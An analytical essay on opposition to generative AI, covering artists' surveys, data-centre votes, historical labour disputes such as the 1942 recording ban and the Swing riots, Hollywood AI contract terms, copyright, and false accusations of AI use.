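People often treat two complaints about authenticity as one. The first is deception, as when someone passes off a generated picture as their own drawing. This complaint isn't specific to art, since the stocking makers of 1811 had a similar grievance against hosiers who sold cut-ups as the better kind of stocking. The second is that nobody meant the words or chose the image, which lowers readers' ratings even when the text is the same. This complaint makes sense only for expressive work, and it is the only objection to which the popular explanation clearly applies.

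Concern for authenticity can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. A digital artist told Jiang and colleagues that they record most of their works in progress because they fear being falsely accused of using AI. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, note that authors have lost book deals over suspicions of AI writing, and that the accusations have fallen disproportionately on Black and other non-white authors.

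Complaints about power concern who decides how people use AI and who lives with the consequences. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models, have made this a local political issue. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained of higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

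None of those complaints depends on whether art is repetitive, and a town might make much the same ones about a new factory. A town can't hold a vote on an image generator that people use through a browser, but residents can object to a nearby data centre that runs it.

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that "AI" is a poor name for the target of this anger because it can mean too many things, including a technique, a chatbot, a company's whole infrastructure or an imagined machine that escapes human control. They describe protest posters showing killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Treating these as one thing, they argue, makes AI look like a single agent with a will of its own. This suits the companies because it advertises their products as immensely powerful and draws attention away from the people who decide what to build.

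Their point about the word is sound, and it applies to surveys too. A games artist who tells GDC that generative AI is bad for the industry may be thinking of stolen pictures, a recent layoff or AI's electricity use, and the survey counts all of these objections in the same 52 per cent. Luccioni and LaCroix make a similar mistake when they cite the figures from Jiang and colleagues as evidence of a massive rejection of AI by "the artistic community", although Jiang and colleagues say explicitly that their findings don't represent all professional artists.

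The argument is weaker as a criticism of protesters, because many of them have specific objections. People voting against a data centre know which building they oppose and why, and an illustrator who refuses to use Midjourney understands what it does. But these are separate disputes, even if newspapers call both opposition to AI. A developer that paid for its own power and water might win over many of the voters, but that wouldn't help the illustrator.

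## Whether the backlash lasts and what it has changed

Transformer's forecast that the backlash against AI will fail conflates whether opposition will last with whether it will succeed. Opposition might fade because people get used to the software, give up, or win terms they can accept, and in the last case it would have succeeded. Opposition could also last for decades without winning anything.

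### Seventeen painters

The best evidence on whether the backlash fades comes from China. For *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), Meng, Chen and colleagues recruited 17 digital painters in 2021, before the public had good image generators, and questioned them every year until 2025. Eleven worked professionally for game studios, publishers or design firms, and six painted as a hobby. Each year the painters rated a list of statements from 0 to 10.

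| Average agreement | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I tend to be positive about using generative AI in creative work | 2.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Copyright and authorship of AI works need clarifying | 7.8 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

Painters' opinion of AI was lowest in 2022, when AI pictures began to fill Chinese art forums. Words such as "ugly" and "trash" came up 155 times in that year's interviews, 34 times in 2023, and hardly at all in 2024. The pictures had improved, so complaints about their quality became less convincing. The painters were also under pressure. One said in 2024 that AI could finish in a minute a picture that took ten days by hand, and that colleagues were already using it. This painter still thought the handmade work was better, but added that this "doesn't matter".

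*Where Does the Human End?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same interviews, with no new round. Of the 14 painters counted in 2025, five reported falling pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment, and six were tired of how alike AI pictures looked. One illustrator had gone from one concept drawing a week to three or four a day for about the same money, and clients now asked for extra revisions because the work was quick. Others divided the work with AI. A hobbyist sketched by hand, let AI lay down the base colours, then corrected and finished the picture. A professional used AI for backgrounds but never for a character's face.

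We can't learn much about artists elsewhere from seventeen volunteers in one country, especially since Chinese game and comic studios put a lot of weight on speed. The records are also slightly inconsistent. The first paper lists one painter as having left the study after 2022, then quotes him on his pay in 2025. The jump between 2022 and 2024 is too large for this to explain, but the drop from 8.1 to 7.6 is too small to read much into.

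The games survey points the other way, since its respondents' opinion of generative AI worsened sharply between 2024 and 2026. The two results can be reconciled, because a painter who is positive about using AI at work could also tell a survey that it is ruining the trade, and several painters came close to saying so in the 2025 interviews. Programmers, too, have been using AI more while liking it less. When a job depends on the software, people seem to stop refusing to use it within a few years, while their grievances about pay and copyright remain. The hobbyist painters fit this pattern, because nobody could make them use AI and they ended up less positive than the professionals, at about 6 against nearly 8, though that comparison covers only eight people.

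### The recording ban

American musicians in the 1940s objected to recording technology but went on using it and got paid for it. Records were replacing live bands in bars and on the radio. In response, members of the American Federation of Musicians, led by James Petrillo, refused to make records but could still play live, including on the radio, according to University of Oregon's *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes*. The ban lasted from 1 August 1942 to 11 November 1944, according to University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942*.

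In February 1943 the musicians' union proposed that record companies pay it a fixed royalty to share among unemployed musicians. *The Silence Was Deafening*, an account by the union's New York branch, Local 802 AFM, calls the idea novel because it asked employers to share responsibility for unemployment caused by new technology. The companies refused to pay into a fund that the union alone controlled, and asked the National War Labor Board to send the musicians back to work. Decca settled that autumn, but the two biggest companies, RCA Victor and Columbia, held out for another year.

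*When Musicians Went on Strike — and Won* (2022), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, reports that more than six hundred labels eventually signed. For every record sold, they paid a fee into a fund that hired musicians to give free public concerts. The article says the fund was the country's largest employer of musicians for decades. Petrillo expected it to bring in $4 million a year, according to the trade paper Motion Picture Herald (1944).

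The union's victory had limits. In 1947 Congress outlawed funds under a union's sole control, and after a second recording ban in 1948 an independent trustee took over the payments. Singers, most of whom weren't in the union, had kept recording with vocal groups instead of bands, which probably hastened the decline of the big bands. Records kept replacing live music throughout the dispute.

The fund did not depend on music being an art. In late 1944 the Herald listed other Hollywood unions that wanted fees on a similar basis, and the stagehands' union had already asked producers for 5 per cent of its members' studio payroll. The musicians had leverage because a company that wanted a new record needed people to play on it, whereas illustrators have no such leverage over the owner of an image generator.

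### Threshing machines

The second precedent is the threshing of grain, which was highly repetitive work. Farm labourers spent much of the winter indoors beating grain with flails, and this could supply half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do the work of five. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking the machines, and the unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on officials. People called these the Captain Swing riots, after the invented name on threatening letters sent to farmers.

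In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched sixty regional newspapers and farming surveys for mentions of threshing machines, then matched them to riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of the parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of those with one.

That doesn't prove the machines caused the riots, because farmers may have avoided buying them where they expected trouble, or something else may have encouraged both. Caprettini and Voth addressed this problem by comparing parishes with different soil. The amount of heavy clay in a parish affected how much wheat its farmers grew, and wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh at a profit. Soil therefore influenced who bought a machine, but had no other obvious way of affecting riots. Parishes whose soil favoured the machines had more riots. This method gives about six extra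 incidents per recorded machine, against 0.4 in a simple comparison. Six is hard to believe, but newspapers mentioned only some of the machines, so each recorded one probably represents several.

The American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), an interview with Voth, says the riots were never just resistance to technology, and also mentions a poor harvest and news of revolution in France. Machines led to more rioting where landowners had enclosed the commons. Parishes close to manufacturing towns had fewer riots, presumably because a labourer who lost his winter's threshing could find other work there. If that applies today, opposition to generative AI depends partly on whether displaced illustrators and junior programmers can find other work.

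The riots may also have slowed the adoption of machines, but this is less certain. In *Rage Against the Machines*, a 2017 working paper revised in 2019, Voth and Caprettini report that farmers in the worst-affected areas adopted fewer labour-saving machines after 1832, and that patenting there was lower for decades. The abstract of the 2020 article omits these findings, so they deserve less weight than the rest. Fear of another riot could explain them, but so could low wages, which also delayed the power loom in Ulster.

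Many farmers also agreed to a minimum wage. But a special commission passed 252 death sentences on the rioters. The authorities carried out only 19 of them, and sent hundreds of other rioters to Australia as convicts.

### What the Hollywood unions won

Workers have won their clearest gains on generative AI so far through two strikes in 2023, by Hollywood's screenwriters (148 days) and actors (118 days). As in the musicians' case, the studios still needed the strikers.

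Studios pay less for rewriting a script than for writing an original one, so the writers worried that a studio could have a chatbot produce a bad draft and hire a writer at the lower rate to fix it. Under the 2023 contract, AI text doesn't count as source material, so it can't reduce a writer's pay or credit. Studios must also tell writers when they give them AI-generated text. They can't require writers to use AI, but a writer may use it if the studio agrees. The two sides couldn't agree on whether studios may train models on scripts, and the union reserved the right to argue that they may not.

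The actors won control over digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's face, body or voice. A studio needs the actor's consent to make one, and if it uses the replica in place of an actor it has hired, it must pay for the days the actor would have worked. For a wholly invented performer, the studio only has to notify the union and bargain.

Little of this depends on creative work being special. Translators share the screenwriters' complaint, because agencies pay them less to correct a machine's translation than to write their own, and the writers' rule would suit them too. A call-centre worker whose employer clones her voice could use the actors' rule. Dockworkers won even stronger protection without claiming to be creative. Their 2025 contract keeps fully automated equipment out of the ports it covers.

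The gains went to workers whose unions could stop production. Most American illustrators and novelists are freelancers, whom antitrust law treats as separate businesses, so they could break the law by agreeing on a common price.

These protections also expire. The writers' contract ran to 1 May 2026 and the actors' to 30 June, so both unions had to bargain over AI again. Before its talks, the actors' union suggested a fee on synthetic performers, which the press called the "Tilly tax" after Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated actress. Such a fee would revive Petrillo's idea of making the machine's owner pay towards the work it displaces.

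### Only humans can be authors

American copyright protects only works by human authors. In March 2025, a federal appeals court ruled against the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who had applied to register a picture with his software named as its sole author. A studio that generates a cartoon character from a short prompt may therefore be unable to stop others from copying the character, which gives the studio a reason to pay an illustrator.

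The Copyright Office was applying this rule long before image generators existed, though opponents of AI sometimes treat it as a victory. The rule is also easy to satisfy in part. In 2023 the Office protected the text and arrangement of a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the individual pictures its author had made with Midjourney. The rule isn't universal either. In November 2023 a Beijing court found that a man who had made a picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion held copyright in it, because his prompts and settings reflected his own choices.

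The copyright rule favours human authorship, which includes code and instruction manuals as well as poems. American patent law similarly requires a human inventor. The copyright rule doesn't help welders or dockworkers, whose work nobody can copyright.

### Bans and labels

Some institutions have refused or restricted AI work. Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to fans, banned music made wholly or largely by AI in January 2026. The Grammy awards accept songs with some AI in them but give prizes only to human creators. The Vault artists' collective in Belfast barred AI-generated goods from its 2025 Christmas market. The Star's *Belfast artists ban 'cannibalising' AI art at festive market* (2025) reports that the collective thought AI was cannibalising the work of low-paid creatives. A market of potters or bakers could give the same reason for barring factory-made goods. The Grammy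 rule is different because it makes sense only if a prize is for a person's achievement, though sport has similar rules.

Strict bans can penalize people who did little wrong. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards took back their Game of the Year prize from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because its studio had used generative AI during development. The AI pictures were placeholders that the studio said it had removed soon after release. A month earlier the Ockham New Zealand Book Awards had ruled out books by Stephanie Johnson and Elizabeth Smither because their publisher's designer had used AI on the covers, although nobody had accused either author of using AI to write.

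Disclosure is a milder demand. Since 2024 Steam, the largest shop for computer games, has required developers to say whether their games contain AI-generated material. Amazon asks authors the same question about self-published books but doesn't share the answers with readers.

The European Union's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. Its transparency duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies that supply generators must mark their output so that software can detect it, though European lawmakers later moved to give generators already on the market a few more months to comply. People who publish a deepfake, meaning a realistic fake of a real person, place or event, must say that it is one. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must say that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

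These rules are meant to prevent deception, and they don't give art extra protection. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, its maker only has to disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A publisher can sell an AI-written novel without a label, because a novel isn't published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Act therefore won't help readers choose fiction written by people.

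### Who paid in 2026

Hank Green makes popular science videos on YouTube. In the summer of 2026 he said "I appreciate the pushback" in one of them, and viewers who recognised the phrase as a chatbot habit concluded that AI had written his script. *Hank Green AI controversy raises questions for science communicators* (Randolph, 2026) reports that the line was his own. But he then admitted to relying heavily on ChatGPT for research, apologised, and said he would make videos more slowly. He also paused several of his channels, according to *YouTuber Hank Green Apologises* (Kanchwala, 2026). In a post quoted in *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use* (Pearl, 2026), Green called his use of AI "careless" and said it had cut him off from how other people felt about it.

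Many games developers think AI is acceptable for research as long as players never see its output. Green's viewers didn't accept that distinction. Their complaint was about trust, and a patient might say the same of a doctor who looked everything up in a chatbot. The dispute then spread. *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026) describes how, by late August, other creators and the brands that work with them were reconsidering their own use of AI. *Authors face backlash for participation in 2022 Google AI study* (Miller, 2026) reports that thirteen authors came under attack the same month for having joined a little-known Google study in 2022. People are now blaming writers for something that hardly anyone minded at the time, which suggests the backlash isn't fading.

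In February, Calgary's public library advertised a paid summer residency for an artist who worked with AI, and more than 1,300 people signed a petition against it. Local artists raised environmental and ethical concerns, and one illustrator called the advertisement "very demoralizing" in CTV News' *Local artists decry Calgary Public Library residency program*. The residency went ahead with Paul Freeman, who had built his own program for generating very large pictures tile by tile. Freeman said in LiveWire Calgary's *Calgary Public Library's AI artist's controversial residency draws to a close* (2026) that musicians had complained about recorded sound for a hundred years before they stopped, though he didn't mention that some of them had won a fund. He expected the opposition to AI to fade too, saying, "I'm pretty confident that this moment is going to settle."

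Jordan Wieben, who organised the petition, had once been an artist in residence himself. Wieben (2026), in *Final Update*, writes that he applied for the post with the list of signatures as his portfolio, sent the library some 30,000 words, and met its staff. He thought they regretted how they had presented the residency. The library's board told him that talking to artists had improved how it chose the resident, and an illustrator who refuses to use AI helped with the selection. Wieben also heard that next year's residency was unlikely to involve AI. The campaign failed to stop the first AI residency but may have prevented a second, though this is his own account. He ended up less certain of his position, and feared that the library would now be too timid to discuss AI openly.

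The Belfast case is stranger because the pictures were themselves a criticism of AI. In July 2026, Belfast Exposed, a photography gallery, included Johnny Sheridan's *Galatea* in a show by nine graduates. The series uses AI-generated images to tell the story of a man's failed romance with a robot girlfriend, and raises the question of whether AI makes misogyny worse. Campaigners demanded its removal and an apology, and called for a boycott. The gallery replied that the views in the show were the artists' own, then held a public debate.

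Creative Bloq's *Everyone in this AI art row has a point* points to four other recent exhibitions that used AI as prominently without drawing anything like this reaction. One was by Refik Anadol, whose studio compiled the 35 million architectural images his model learned from. Sheridan used ordinary generators whose makers had scraped other people's pictures. If that difference explains the reaction, the objection was mainly about consent. But the comparison is loose, since the shows also differed in fame, city and subject, and not all four presented AI images as finished works.

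These disputes harmed a YouTuber, a library, a small gallery and some authors, while the companies that build AI models lost nothing directly. Pressure may simply work on targets like these, because protesters can email a library board and a gallery depends on local goodwill. As a result, the people harmed most are often those who have tried to discuss AI in public.

### Accusing the wrong person

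Ben Moran, a digital artist in Vietnam, posted a fantasy painting to Reddit's largest art forum at the end of 2022, and a moderator banned him because it looked AI-generated. When he offered to show his working files, the moderator answered that it didn't matter whether he had painted it and that he should find a different style.

Judging by eye produces a lot of mistakes like this. In the blog test of 50 pictures, people took 37 per cent of the human pictures for AI and recognised 58 per cent of the AI ones. Suppose a competition receives 1,000 pictures by people and 100 from image generators, and its judges are as accurate as those readers. The judges would accuse 370 honest artists and catch 58 cheats, so about six in seven of the accused would be innocent. Real judges would presumably do better, because they needn't accuse anyone when they aren't sure, whereas the test made readers guess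 every time.

Detection software has also been unreliable. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which on average wrongly classified 61 per cent of them as AI-written. The detectors were flagging plain, predictable vocabulary, which many people use when writing in a second language. Newer detectors such as Pangram are much better, but they miss most passages written by a model fine-tuned on one author's books, so a determined cheat can still avoid detection.

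Some artists record their work in progress in case they are accused of using AI. This takes time, and the recordings help only while they are hard to fake. Since 2024, free software has been able to turn a finished picture into a plausible video of someone painting it.
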